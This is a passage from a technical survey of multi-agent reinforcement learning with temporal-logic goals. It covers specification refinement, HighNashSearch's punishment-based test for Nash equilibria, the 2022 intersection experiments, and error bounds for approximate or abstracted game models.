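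1. It shrinks the target region to the part that runs actually reach, and removes from the safe set the states that led to failures.
2. It adds an intermediate subgoal around the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It separates the starting states that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps only the good ones.
4. It adds a detour through another subgoal that already has an edge to the target.

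In tests that isolated one fault each, shrinking a target region that included a blocked room raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. Adding an intermediate subgoal raised it from 20% to 90%, and restricting the starting states raised it from 40% to 80%. On randomly generated maps of 100 rooms, the success rate of the whole task rose from about 20% to between 50% and 60%. The repairs depend on successful runs. When Ambadkar and colleagues paired AutoSpec with a learner that spread its effort across all edges at once, some edges never succeeded, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to use in repairing them.

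The splitting repair would solve the hall problem by keeping the right side and dropping the left. For the two robots, a designer could add the subgoal "robot 1 has come out of corridor A" before robot 2 enters A. Robot 2 would then have a component that succeeds with probability 0.95, and robot 2's part of the gap would disappear.

Extending the method to games would require several further results, starting with which goals determine the payoffs. AutoSpec guarantees that a run satisfying the refined goal also satisfies the original one. That is enough for a candidate policy, but checking deviations requires the converse, that a run satisfying the original goal also satisfies the refined one, which is false in general. Suppose refinement narrowed robot 2's goal to crossing by corridor B. Waiting and taking A would then count as a failure, and (A, B) would look like an exact equilibrium even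 though robot 2 could still gain 0.15 under its original goal. A version for games would have to use the refined graph only to propose policies and measure payoffs with the original goals.

Refinement would also have to keep the old policies. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, adding components cannot increase κ, because the best component on the longer list is at least as good as the best on the original. But the repairs that shrink regions replace old edges with new ones. A state that was a dead end in the sampled runs may be useful once another agent behaves differently, so removing it can increase the gap.

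Even a method that only adds policies can temporarily leave players with more to gain by deviating, because the longer list may have a different equilibrium. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give an example with three strategies per player. They add up the best payoffs the two players could get against each other's current strategy. With only the first strategy on each list, the total is 2. The best response to the first strategy is the second, so the algorithm adds it and both players switch to it. But the third strategy beats the second by a wider margin, so the total rises to 4. To fix this, they choose each player's mixture from the list while allowing the opponent any strategy, and they prove that the total then never rises. The proof relies on one player's gain being the other's loss, which is not true of the robots or the cars.

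The trigger for a repair would also have to change. AutoSpec looks for failing edges, but in φ² the edge for blue, green and orange succeeds in training, and the missing subgoal shows up only when black deviates. A program for games would need to identify successful deviations and derive subgoals from them, either for the deviator or for the agents that could have blocked the deviation.

It could also add the profitable deviation itself to the list instead of adding subgoals, as the restricted-game methods do. If the process ends because no agent has a best response outside the list, κ is zero. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) proves the bound ε + 2η under this condition. With exact best responses the process must end, because a finite-horizon game has finitely many deterministic policies, but it may have to add an enormous number of them first.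 Adding subgoals also takes a lot of computation, because the number of path policies grows steeply with the number of subgoals per agent.

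## Punishing deviations and testing equilibrium in the environment

A designer can test each path policy against every deviation the environment allows, instead of lengthening the list of path policies. Jothimurugan and colleagues do this in the second half of their method, HighNashSearch. This part takes the path policies in descending order of estimated welfare and checks whether the other agents could make every deviation unprofitable by reacting to it. It returns the first path policy that passes, together with the reactions that enforce it, or reports that it found no equilibrium.

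### Following the path until someone leaves it

A path policy π is deterministic, so after any history it prescribes exactly one action for each agent. Every agent can therefore work out what the others should have done and compare it with what they did. HighNashSearch extends π with punishment strategies, one for each ordered pair of agents. Agent i follows π until some agent j deviates from it, then switches to its punishment strategy τ_ij for the rest of the run. The extended joint policy is written π ⋈ τ.

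The other agents punish only the first agent to depart. If two depart at the same step, a fixed rule, such as choosing the agent with the lower number, decides which one to punish. Any fixed rule works, because a Nash equilibrium only requires that no agent can gain by deviating alone.

The agents must be able to see each other's actions. Suppose π tells the black car to move and it stays where it is. Its move may have failed, which happens 5% of the time, or it may have chosen to stay, and the cars' locations are the same in both cases. Agents that saw only locations would have to sometimes punish a car whose move had failed, or leave some deviations unpunished. Games in which agents take turns and moves never fail avoid this problem. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2019) uses the same construction in such games, with a function that gives, for each history, the first player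 to leave the agreed run, which is the player whose turn it was.

Determinism matters for a similar reason. In equilibrium, agent 2 in the matching game tosses a fair coin every round. If agent 2 shows heads three times in a row, the other agent cannot tell whether agent 2 is still tossing the coin. The punishment strategies may be random, since the check considers only one deviator and assumes the punishers comply.

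Even with visible actions, the others react one step late. A deviator keeps whatever it gains from its first unexpected move.

### The deviation value

Let τ[j] stand for all the punishment strategies that the other agents hold ready against agent j. Agent j's deviation value is

dev_j = min over τ[j] of max over π′_j of J_j(π′_j, (π ⋈ τ)_−j).

For a given set of punishments, the inner maximum is the most that agent j can get from any policy in the environment. The outer minimum is the smallest this value can be over all sets of punishments. Agent j can always keep following π, so dev_j is never below J_j(π).

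Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that some set of punishments turns π into an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when

dev_j ≤ J_j(π) + ε for every agent j.

The proof uses the fact that punishments change nothing while everyone complies, so J_j(π ⋈ τ) = J_j(π). If some τ makes π ⋈ τ an ε-equilibrium, then agent j can get at most J_j(π) + ε against τ. Since dev_j is a minimum over all punishments, it is also at most J_j(π) + ε. Conversely, suppose dev_j ≤ J_j(π) + ε for every agent j, and let τ* contain the best punishments against each one. Agent j can then get at most dev_j by deviating, which is at most ε more than it gets by complying, so π ⋈ τ* is an ε-equilibrium.

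The second half of the proof needs a single τ* that is best against every agent at once. Such a τ* exists because the punishments against different agents do not interfere with each other. When the test is for a deviation by the black car, no other car deviates, so the strategies for punishing the green car go unused. The problem for four cars therefore splits into four problems, one for each possible deviator.

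The inner maximum ranges over every policy in the environment, not over a list of components, so the condition contains no deviation gap κ. The largest difference dev_j − J_j(π) is the exploitability of π ⋈ τ* itself.

In games without chance, the condition matters only for agents that fail under π. Gutierrez and colleagues characterise the equilibria of such games using punishment regions. The region for agent j contains the states from which the other agents, acting as one player, can keep j from meeting its goal. A run in which j fails is part of an equilibrium only if every step by which j could leave the run leads into that region. From there, the others can punish j with a memoryless strategy.

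### Two robots again, and whether a threat is credible

In the two-corridor example, robot 2 gained 0.15 by waiting until robot 1 had left corridor A and then using it, but this assumed that robot 1 ignores the wait. Suppose instead that robot 1 stops inside corridor A as soon as robot 2 waits, and that robot 2 then succeeds with probability at most 0.7 whatever it does next. Complying gives robot 2 a success probability of 0.8, so dev_2 = 0.8 and it gains nothing by deviating. Robot 1 cannot improve on its 0.9, so the joint choice (A, B) is an exact equilibrium.

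Now suppose that blocking the corridor delays robot 1 so much that its own chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The joint policy is still a Nash equilibrium, because robot 2 never waits and robot 1 never has to block. But if robot 2 did wait, robot 1 would do much better to carry on than to block. If robot 2 expected robot 1 to carry on, it would wait.

Here the threat also protects a worse outcome against a change that makes neither robot worse off. If robot 1 ignored the wait, it would still succeed with probability 0.9 and robot 2 with probability 0.95, for an average of 0.925 instead of 0.85. HighNashSearch would have tried the waiting plan first if it had been on the list, but the test cannot add a profitable deviation to the list, and the punishment hides the existence of one.

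Like the refusal to sign in Brice's example, Robot 1's threat is not credible, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium would exclude it. *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (2021) notes that some Nash equilibria exist only because of such threats.

When play can go on forever, a game may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, the kind that requires threats to be credible. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026), in *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, cite a two-player example. The players alternate, and each can stop the game or continue. Player 1 ranks player 2's stopping first, its own stopping second and endless play last. Player 2 ranks endless play first, its own stopping second and player 1's stopping last. If player 2 plans to stop, player 1 continues. If player 1 always continues, player 2 also continues because it prefers endless play.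 Player 1 then does better to stop, which gives player 2 a reason to stop first, and the cycle repeats. The paper also shows that deciding whether a suitable equilibrium exists generally takes exponential time for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria. If the number of payoff levels per player is fixed, the problem is in PSPACE for Nash equilibria but remains EXPTIME-complete for subgame-perfect equilibria.

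With a finite horizon, subgame-perfect equilibria always exist, so the designer can require credible threats. The designer can compute such an equilibrium for every state and remaining time by backward induction, and have the agents switch to it after any departure from π. The extended policy is subgame-perfect if no agent can gain by a first departure at any point along the path. In the two-robot example, the robots would carry on after a wait, robot 2 would gain 0.15, and (A, B) would fail the test. The drawback is that many high-welfare plans need harsher punishments than an equilibrium provides.

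Some harsh threats are credible when goals are simply met or failed. Once the black car has crossed ahead of green, green's goal has failed and nothing green does afterwards can change its payoff, so a subgame-perfect equilibrium allows it to punish black. The wording of the goals then matters a great deal. In the intersection game, black's goal excludes only collisions that involve black. If it excluded every collision on the road, green and orange could answer black's manoeuvre by crashing into each other, which would not lower their payoffs because both have already lost. Black's deviation value would drop to almost zero, and the plan in which everyone except black succeeds would pass the test.

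How much credibility matters also depends on who controls the agents. If one designer installs fixed programs in all the robots, they will carry out their threats whether or not doing so benefits them. If each robot belongs to a different owner, or replans during the run, a threat like robot 1's is a weak deterrent. With fixed programs, however, a single faulty action by one robot would trigger a punishment that ruins the run for both.

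### The test as a two-player game

To calculate dev_j, Jothimurugan and colleagues build a zero-sum game between agent j, who wants to meet its goal, and a single opponent who chooses the actions of all the other agents. A state of this game has four parts:

- the environment's state s;
- the position m on the path, which determines the actions that π prescribes;
- the state q of an automaton for agent j's goal;
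- a flag that records whether agent j has departed from π.

While the flag is down, the opponent's choices have no effect, and the other agents take the actions that π prescribes. When agent j deviates from π, the flag goes up, and the opponent's choices take effect from the next step. This builds the rule "follow π, then punish" into the game, so the opponent can be an unconstrained player.

Adding rewards to the automaton makes it a reward machine. It gives a reward of 1 whenever it enters an accepting state and −1 whenever it leaves one. If the blue car crosses first and later crashes, it receives 1 and then −1, for a total of 0. The total is 1 exactly when the run satisfies the goal. The machine gives the reward for each state one step late, so the two-player game lasts H + 1 steps.

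The game has at most 2|S||M||Q_j| states, where |M| is the number of positions on the path and |Q_j| is the number of states in agent j's automaton. For four cars with five locations each, a path of at most four edges and a three-state automaton, the bound is 2 × 625 × 4 × 3 = 15,000. The exact product game for the same cars had up to 556,875 states. The test uses a smaller game mainly because its states need no clock and only the deviator's automaton, since the opponent only aims to make agent j fail.

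A program solves the game backwards from the last step. At each state the two sides face a one-step game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a linear program finds its value. For one car against three, the one-step game is a table with two rows and eight columns.

When the plan is for black to wait while the others cross, black can deviate by moving immediately. The flag goes up only after that move, and by then black is usually in the intersection with blue out of the way. Green can then drive at black, but the two collide only if black's next move fails. Black's deviation value therefore remains about 0.86, the success rate of this manoeuvre when nobody reacts, so no punishment can make the plan an equilibrium.

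One step of the reduction needs more care than the proof gives it. The opponent in the two-player game can randomize over joint actions for all the punishers, which separate punishment strategies cannot always reproduce. Suppose a deviator can leave through gate A or gate B, and blocking a gate takes two robots. If both robots follow the same coin toss, they block the deviator's gate half the time. If each tosses its own coin, they do so only a quarter of the time, and no other independent choice guarantees better. The deviator's value is therefore 0.5 in the two-player game, but it can get 0.75 against independent punishers.

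If the agreed plan gives that agent 0.5, the test would pass a joint policy even though the agent could gain 0.25 by deviating. This problem does not arise with two agents, where there is only one punisher, or when the best punishment is deterministic. Otherwise, the designer can give the punishers a shared sequence of random numbers that the deviator cannot see.

### Estimating the environment and the margin for error

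The test requires transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. HighNashSearch estimates them once and reuses the estimates for every candidate and every agent. It starts from the initial state, tries every joint action K times, records where each attempt leads, and repeats this at every new state it finds. Like the training of the edge policies, this requires a simulator that can restart from any state seen before.

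The sample size K comes from three inputs: the precision δ, the failure probability p and the size of the game. With

K = (2|S|²|M|²|Q|²H⁴/δ²) · log(2|S|²|A|/p),

where |Q| is the size of the largest reward machine, every estimated deviation value is within δ of the true one, with probability at least 1 − p. This holds for all path policies and all agents at once, so testing many candidates does not use up the guarantee.

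The program then accepts π only if the estimated deviation value is at most J_j(π) + ε − δ for every agent j. Against the computed punishments, agent j can get at most δ more than the estimate, and so at most J_j(π) + ε. If HighNashSearch returns a joint policy, that policy is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium of the environment with probability at least 1 − p. The proof holds for exact J_j(π), so a program that estimates it by simulation would have to widen the margin by the error of that estimate.

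The margin also causes some false rejections. With accurate estimates and the settings of the 2022 experiments (ε = 0.06 and δ = 0.01), a path policy is certain to pass if no agent can gain more than 0.04 and certain to fail if some agent can gain more than 0.06. If the largest possible gain is between these values, the result depends on the sampling.

This guarantee refers to the environment's own states, and so does its cost. Each state needs a number of samples proportional to |S|², so the total grows with |S|³:

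O( (|S|³|M|²|Q|⁴|A|H⁴/δ²) · log(|S||A|/p) ).

Abstract graphs make the number of candidates independent of |S|, but the bound for testing them still depends on |S|. Adding a car multiplies the number of states by five and the number of joint actions by two, which raises the bound by a factor of about 250.

The formula is also far too conservative to use. For four cars, ten steps, δ = 0.01 and p = 0.05, it requires about 2 × 10¹⁷ samples of each state and joint action. Jothimurugan and colleagues set K to 1,000, so the 1 − p guarantee does not cover their experiments. Their evidence that the returned policies are equilibria comes from the separate measurement described below.

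### The 2022 experiments

The main experiments used five sets of goals at the intersection. Each method had ten runs per set and 24 hours per run.

- φ¹ has three cars. Two from the north want to cross before the one from the east, which wants to cross before both and starts one step closer.
- φ² has the four cars of the running example, except that blue need not keep its distance.
- φ³ is the running example itself.
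- φ⁴ has three cars whose goals are compatible. The first wants to cross before the other two, the second only wants to cross, and the third wants to cross before the second.
- φ⁵ has two cars from the north and three from the east, and each group wants to cross before the other.

HighNashSearch was compared with two other methods. Nash value iteration (NVI), the baseline mentioned earlier, solves the whole estimated game backwards. In MAQRM, each car runs its own Q-learning with a reward machine for its goal. MAQRM was designed for teams with a common goal and is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

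Each cell of the table gives average social welfare and then average ε_min, the largest gain that any single car could find by retraining against the others with Q-learning. This gain is a lower bound on exploitability.

| Goals | Cars | HighNashSearch | NVI | MAQRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ¹ | 3 | 0.33, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.51 |
| φ² | 4 | 0.55, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.20 |
| φ³ | 4 | 0.49, 0.00 | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.11, 0.22 |
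| φ⁴ | 3 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.00 (4 runs) | 0.23, 0.39 |
| φ⁵ | 5 | 0.58, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.01 (7 runs) | no run finished |

All ten runs finished except where noted in the table. HighNashSearch and NVI both came close to an equilibrium, while MAQRM never did. HighNashSearch and NVI differed mainly in welfare, and the gap was widest on φ² and φ⁵, where nearly every car failed to achieve its goal under NVI's equilibria.

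NVI scored higher on φ⁴, but its 0.98 is an average over the four runs that finished. HighNashSearch finished all ten, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Two or three runs in which only two of the three cars succeeded would produce HighNashSearch's average and spread. Since the goals are compatible, training may have been too short for one edge in those runs.

The ε_min on φ² has a standard deviation of 0.02. This is about what we would expect if, as guessed earlier, blue happened to block the gap in two or three of the ten runs, since black can gain about 0.04 in those runs and nothing in the others.

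NVI's running time probably comes from the games it solves at each state. HighNashSearch needs only the value of a two-player zero-sum game, which a linear program finds quickly. NVI needs the best equilibrium of a game among all the cars, which is much harder to compute. Sampling also takes many steps in both methods. NVI used 12.6 million steps with four cars and 80.6 million with five, and HighNashSearch used 62.2 million with five.

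Jothimurugan and colleagues warn that choosing the best equilibrium at each step need not give the best equilibrium overall. This can happen in a game where agent 1 first decides whether to help agent 2, which lowers agent 1's chance of success from 1 to 0.9, and agent 2 then decides whether to open a door that agent 1 must pass through. Agent 2's goal depends only on the help, so it is indifferent about the door. NVI picks the ending with the higher welfare whether or not agent 1 helped, so agent 2 always opens the door. Agent 1 therefore has no reason to help, and the payoffs are 1 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2. If agent 2 opened the door only after receiving help, the payoffs would be 0.9 and 1. The threat to keep the door closed is credible because carrying it out would not lower agent 2's payoff, but the step-by-step choice rules it out.

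In one of the two further environments in the appendix, three agents drive along a single lane. HighNashSearch reached an average welfare of 1.00 on five of six sets of goals and 0.67 on the sixth, in which two agents compete to arrive first. NVI matched it on three sets and scored 0.33, 0.33 and 0.00 on the others. All three agents could have succeeded on two of those, so the paper's remark that NVI does about as well as HighNashSearch whenever the goals are compatible needs qualifying.

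In the other environment, two agents visit corners of a 4 × 4 grid without colliding. On the three shortest tasks, NVI's welfare was 1.00 and HighNashSearch's was 0.95 to 0.99, but NVI finished only four of its ten runs on the third. On the longest task, NVI's welfare fell to 0.13 and HighNashSearch's to 0.86.

### What a failed search leaves open

Even if HighNashSearch returns nothing, the environment has an equilibrium in randomized policies, as every finite game with a fixed horizon does. Adalat and colleagues describe HighNashSearch as a "bespoke enumerate-and-verify procedure" designed for equilibria with high welfare, so its failure means only that none of the candidates it enumerated passed verification.

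Restricting the search to deterministic plans can by itself make it fail. In the matching game with five rounds, the most stable deterministic plan has the two agents match in the first round, which gives agent 2 a payoff of zero. If agent 2 deviates by showing the other side, agent 1 punishes it with fair coin tosses, and agent 2 avoids a match in the remaining four rounds with probability 1/16, or 0.0625. This gain is just above the tolerance of 0.06, and every other deterministic plan gives one of the agents a larger gain from deviating. The search would therefore report a failure, although tossing fair coins from the start is an exact equilibrium. With six rounds, the gain falls to about 0.03 and the plan passes.

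Rejecting a single candidate is much stronger evidence. If the estimates are accurate, some agent could gain more than ε − 2δ by leaving the path, whatever punishments the others used, so no equilibrium with a tolerance of ε − 2δ or less can produce the same play. Learning better punishments would not help, because the calculation already covers all of them. A better-trained edge policy might help, since it would create a different candidate.

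### Learning against many opponents instead

In *SLICR* (November 2026), Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues object that equilibrium methods assume rational opponents, and instead train agents to respond to a varied collection of opponent strategies. The agents' goals are formulas of strategy logic, which extends temporal logic with the phrases "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy".

The order of these phrases changes the meaning. In their example, a ship must cross a small grid without meeting a pirate, and each sees only its own position. A pirate could wait on any given route, so no single route is safe against every pirate strategy. But for every fixed pirate strategy, some route gets the ship through. The deviation value dev_j has the first form, in which the punishers choose one strategy that must work against every deviation.

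SLICR uses robustness instead of maximising the satisfaction probability directly. Robustness is a number that is positive when a run satisfies the formula and larger when it does so by a wider margin. At every step, the learner receives the robustness of the run so far, and it maximises the expected discounted sum of these values over opponents drawn from a training set. A policy with higher average robustness can be less likely to satisfy the formula. For example, a policy that satisfies the formula by a margin of 10 in 90% of runs and violates it by 10 in the rest averages 8, while one that always satisfies it by a margin of 1 averages 1.

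Rafieioskouei and colleagues prove that their objective maximizes the satisfaction probability, but only if such reversals never occur and the learner's internal summary of the opponents' strategies loses no information. They acknowledge that the second condition may be hard to meet when agents see only part of the state.

Neither condition would make the result an equilibrium. The learner improves one side's response to opponents with fixed strategies, and never checks whether those opponents could gain by changing theirs. The paper points out that strategy logic can express the existence of a Nash equilibrium with a single switch from "there is" to "for every". Such a formula has to compare the run in which everyone complies with the runs in which one agent deviates. SLICR's formulas cannot make that comparison because they give each agent one strategy and are evaluated on one run at a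 time.

SLICR performs well in practice against the opponents in its collection and similar ones. On one map of a battle game, it won every match against opponents from its training set, while LIAM, an earlier method for modelling opponents, won about 40%. Against opponents it had not trained with, it won almost 90%, and LIAM hardly any. In a football task with five defenders chasing from behind, agents that adapted to their opponents scored 47 goals in 100 attempts, compared with 12 for a version that used one strategy for all opponents. These results are averages over sampled opponents, whereas dev_j is a worst case over every policy the deviator could choose. An opponent trained to beat the finished SLICR agent could do much better than any in the collection.

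## Approximate models and the size of the error

HighNashSearch tests deviations in an estimated copy of the environment and keeps a margin in case the estimates are slightly off. Similar errors arise in any simplified game that has slightly wrong transition probabilities or merges states that behave similarly but not identically. An equilibrium of such a game is usually only an approximate equilibrium of the environment, and a designer needs to know how large the error is.

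### Errors that add up over a run

The total-variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a car moves with probability 0.950 in the environment and 0.951 in the model, the distance is 0.001. Suppose that for every state and joint action, the model's distribution over next states is within total-variation distance β of the true one.

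Suppose the environment and the model run side by side with the same joint policy. As long as the two runs are identical, the agents have seen the same history and can take the same actions, and the two next states can be drawn together so that they differ with probability at most β. Over H steps, the runs separate with probability at most 1 − (1 − β)^H, which is at most Hβ. Runs that never separate satisfy the same goals. So if Ĵ_i is agent i's satisfaction probability in the model, J_i and Ĵ_i differ by at most Hβ for every joint policy, including those with memory and threats. In the transfer bound for path policies, the estimation error η is then Hβ, and the deviation gap κ is zero because the model allows every policy that the environment allows. An exact equilibrium of the model is therefore a 2Hβ-equilibrium of the environment. With H = 20 and β = 0.001, no agent can gain more than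 0.04 by deviating.

The bound is nearly tight. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes for 20 steps. In the model, it breaks down with probability 0.001 per step on both. In the environment, the probability is 0.002 on the first route and zero on the second. The routes are equally good in the model, so the first is a best choice there, but in the environment switching to the second gains 1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.039.

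The bound is usually much too pessimistic for models built from samples. When all four cars at the intersection choose to move, 1,000 samples typically give a distribution about 0.019 from the true one, if their moves fail independently. Over ten steps, the bound 2Hβ is then 0.38, but the average gains Jothimurugan and colleagues measured with this sample size were at most 0.01. The bound covers the case where every error favours the same deviation, whereas sampling errors fall in both directions and partly cancel. Reducing β to 0.001 would take about 370,000 samples for that joint action in that state alone.

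### Merging states that are only similar

When the model merges states, a deviator in the environment can still tell them apart. The 2Hβ bound holds despite this if all the states in a merged block have the same labels and the same progress towards every goal, and if, for each joint action, every state in the block leads to the next blocks with probabilities within β of the model's.

Suppose the other agents' policies depend only on the block. Let V_k(s) be the most a deviator can achieve from state s with k steps left, and V̂_k(B) the most it can achieve in the model from the block B that contains s. When no steps are left, the two are equal, because progress toward the goals is the same in every state of the block. Each earlier step adds an error of at most β, so V_k(s) ≤ V̂_k(B) + kβ, and a deviator gains at most kβ from seeing the exact state. If β is zero, the merging is exact and the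 equilibrium transfers without loss.

States can be close together without being similar in this sense. Suppose a model of the intersection merged locations 3 and 4. A car at location 3 leaves the block with probability 0.95 when it moves, while a car at location 4 cannot leave it in one step. Any single probability the model assigns to leaving is wrong by at least 0.475 for one of the two locations. Over ten steps the error bound is 9.5, which is too large to constrain payoffs between 0 and 1. A designer could safely merge two lanes in which moves succeed with probabilities 0.950 and 0.952.

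### Why labels must match at the boundary

β measures only errors in movement, so a small β does not limit the loss from a wrong label. Suppose a robot has to reach a docking zone that begins at 5.00 metres, and the model is perfect except that it places the edge at 4.99 metres. A robot with no reason to go farther may stop at 4.99. Its payoff is then 1 in the model and 0 in the environment, where it could gain 1 by driving another centimetre. The policy is an exact equilibrium of a model with β = 0, but its exploitability in the environment is the maximum possible.

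Good policies often make this more likely, because the quickest path to a region ends just inside its edge and the quickest path around an obstacle passes just outside the obstacle's edge. A goal such as G(no collision) is especially sensitive, since one wrong label changes the result of the whole run.

If some labels are wrong, the error in a payoff is at most Hβ plus the probability that the run visits a mislabelled state. For the equilibrium check, that probability must also be small under every deviation, and a deviating agent may benefit from visiting those states.

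A designer who knows roughly where the edges are can avoid the problem by using two sets of labels. The designer counts doubtful states against the agent when evaluating the agreed plan, so its payoff is, if anything, too low, and counts them in the agent's favour when evaluating deviations. If no deviation gains more than ε under these labels, the plan is an (ε + 2Hβ)-equilibrium of the environment.

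### General-sum games and discounted payoffs

Much of the literature bounds the error for discounted payoffs over infinite runs. The most relevant theorem here comes from Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, and it allows any number of agents with any mixture of shared and conflicting interests. Their solution concept is the Markov perfect equilibrium, in which policies depend only on the current state and no agent can gain from any starting state. Suppose the model's one-step rewards are within ρ of the true ones, and its transitions are within β in total variation. An equilibrium of the model is then an α-equilibrium of the environment with

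α ≤ 2(ρ + γβR/(1 − γ)),

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest one-step rewards in the model, and payoffs are scaled by 1 − γ. Wrong labels show up in ρ. If the model pays a reward of 1 for success in a state where the environment pays nothing, ρ is at least 1 and the bound is useless.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon length. For an agent whose only reward is 1 for success at the end, the more detailed form of the theorem bounds the gain in unscaled discounted payoff by 2γβ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.001 this is 0.198, about five times the finite-horizon figure for 20 steps. Subramanian and colleagues point out that their model covers finite horizons if the state includes the time, but the general bound does not use the fact that play stops. The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, where discounted payoffs come closest to satisfaction probabilities.

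They also bound the number of samples needed for each state and joint action. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, whereas HighNashSearch's formula grows with the square of the number of states. The theorem assumes that a single planner draws the samples and computes one equilibrium for all agents. If each agent estimated its own model, the agents might settle on different equilibria. In the two-corridor example, one robot could plan for (A, B) and the other for (B, A), and they would meet in the same corridor.

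### An approximate equilibrium may be far from a true one

Subramanian and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the model is an approximate equilibrium of the environment. It need not be close to any exact equilibrium there. They show that its payoffs are close to those of an exact equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where each player gets at least the value of the game minus α, but leave open whether this holds for other games.

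An approximate equilibrium can have very different payoffs from an exact one, at least in a one-step decision. Suppose robot 1 can hold a door open for robot 2, in which case each succeeds with probability 0.90, or shut it at once, in which case robot 1 succeeds with probability 0.91 and robot 2 never does. In the only exact equilibrium, robot 1 shuts the door. If a model swaps robot 1's two probabilities, an error of just 0.01 in each, robot 1 holds the door in the model's equilibrium. Holding the door is a 0.01-equilibrium of the environment, but it gives robot 2 a payoff of 0.90 instead of the 0 it gets in the exact equilibrium.

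Robots with fixed programs will get the payoffs the model predicted, to within Hβ. But if the owner of robot 1 keeps improving its policy, even a gain of 0.01 may be enough to make the robot shut the door, and robot 2 then loses everything. High welfare in an approximate equilibrium can therefore be fragile even when ε is small.

Doraszelski and Escobar had earlier proved the stronger result that almost all Markov games have finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, and that equilibria of nearby games approximate each of them. Their proof doesn't establish how near the games have to be.

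### Merging states by value in zero-sum games

Instead of comparing where states lead, a method can compare what they are worth. Ishibashi, Abe and Iwasaki (2025), in *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games*, do this for two-player zero-sum games. They merge states if, for every joint action, the equilibrium values differ by at most μ. They then solve the smaller game and apply its equilibrium to the original. The duality gap, which adds up the two players' largest gains from deviating, satisfies

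gap ≤ 12μ/(1 − γ)³.

The three factors of 1/(1 − γ) come from three steps in the proof. The merged game's values are wrong by up to μ/(1 − γ). The value of a best response to the resulting policy can then be wrong by up to 2μ/(1 − γ)². A player who acts on wrong values loses a little value at every step, which adds the third factor.

With γ = 0.9 and a merging error of 0.01, the intermediate bound with the squared factor is 2, and the final bound is 120. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so neither a payoff nor the gap can exceed 10. If a player receives only a single reward of 1 for meeting its goal, the gap is at most 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 would require a merging error of about 0.000004.

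Ishibashi and colleagues tested much coarser merging on a soccer game with 760 states, in which values can differ by at most 2. The gap stayed close to that of the unmerged game for merging errors below about 0.6 and became much worse for larger ones, often because the players got stuck repeating the same moves. The number of states fell almost linearly as the error grew, reaching 1 at an error of 2, so an error of 0.6 would remove only about 30% of them. The researchers solved the full game first to decide which states to merge, and they estimated the gap by Q-learning, which can miss the best deviation.

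A second bound, for merging states with similar rewards and transitions, is 4(1 + γ(|S| − 1))μ/(1 − γ)³. For 760 states and the same γ and μ, it is about 27,000. This bound includes the number of states because the merging condition limits the error in the probability of each next block separately, and many small errors can add up. Total variation limits their sum, so the 2Hβ bound has no factor of |S|.

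Merging states by value is also hard to extend to games like the intersection. In a two-player zero-sum game, a state has the same value in every equilibrium. With several cars and partly compatible goals, its value can differ between equilibria, so there is no single value to compare across states.

### Finite models of continuous games

Real robots have continuous positions, so their environment has infinitely many states. Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024), in *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces*, lay a finite grid over the states and actions, round each state to the nearest grid point and average the costs and transition probabilities over each cell. They prove that an equilibrium of this finite game, applied to the continuous one by rounding, is an ε-equilibrium for any chosen ε > 0 if the grid is fine enough. The result holds for finite horizons and for discounted costs, under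 three assumptions:

- Each agent's one-step cost is bounded and varies continuously with the state and the actions.
- The state and action spaces are compact, which for positions in ordinary space means bounded and including their edges. An extension covers many unbounded state spaces.
- The transitions are setwise continuous, so the chance of landing in any fixed region varies continuously with the current state and the actions.

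A temporal goal meets the first assumption in the exact product game, even though its payoff as a function of position jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a region. The payoff in that game depends only on the automaton's state and the clock, which take finitely many separate values, so it is continuous in the required sense. The region's edge instead affects the transitions. The automaton goes from "open" to "met" with the probability of landing in the region, which varies continuously by the third assumption. A yes-or-no goal over a finite run therefore meets the assumptions if the environment's own movement does and the automaton reads the true position before the model rounds it.

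Movement with smooth random noise meets the third assumption, but the assumption fails if a robot always lands exactly where it aims, because the chance of reaching the region then jumps from 0 to 1 as its aim crosses the edge. Saldi and colleagues show that a weaker kind of continuity, which exact movement can satisfy, is enough for zero-sum games and for teams with a common cost. With a temporal goal, exact movement breaks this weaker condition too, because the automaton's state jumps at the edge.

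The theorem gives no convergence rate, so a designer cannot calculate ε from the grid size, and the required grid can depend on the starting state. If the noise is known, the 2Hβ bound can give a value for ε. Suppose a robot in a ten-metre corridor lands at its target plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. To keep β at 0.001, the cells can be only about half a millimetre wide, so the corridor needs about 20,000 of them. With two such robots the errors add, so the cells must be half that width, and the joint model has about 1.6 billion states.

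### Does a finer abstraction always help?

When there is only one agent, refining an abstraction cannot make the solution worse, as Kroer and Sandholm (2018) describe in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*. With two agents, a more detailed abstraction can give a worse policy, even if the agents' interests are exactly opposed.

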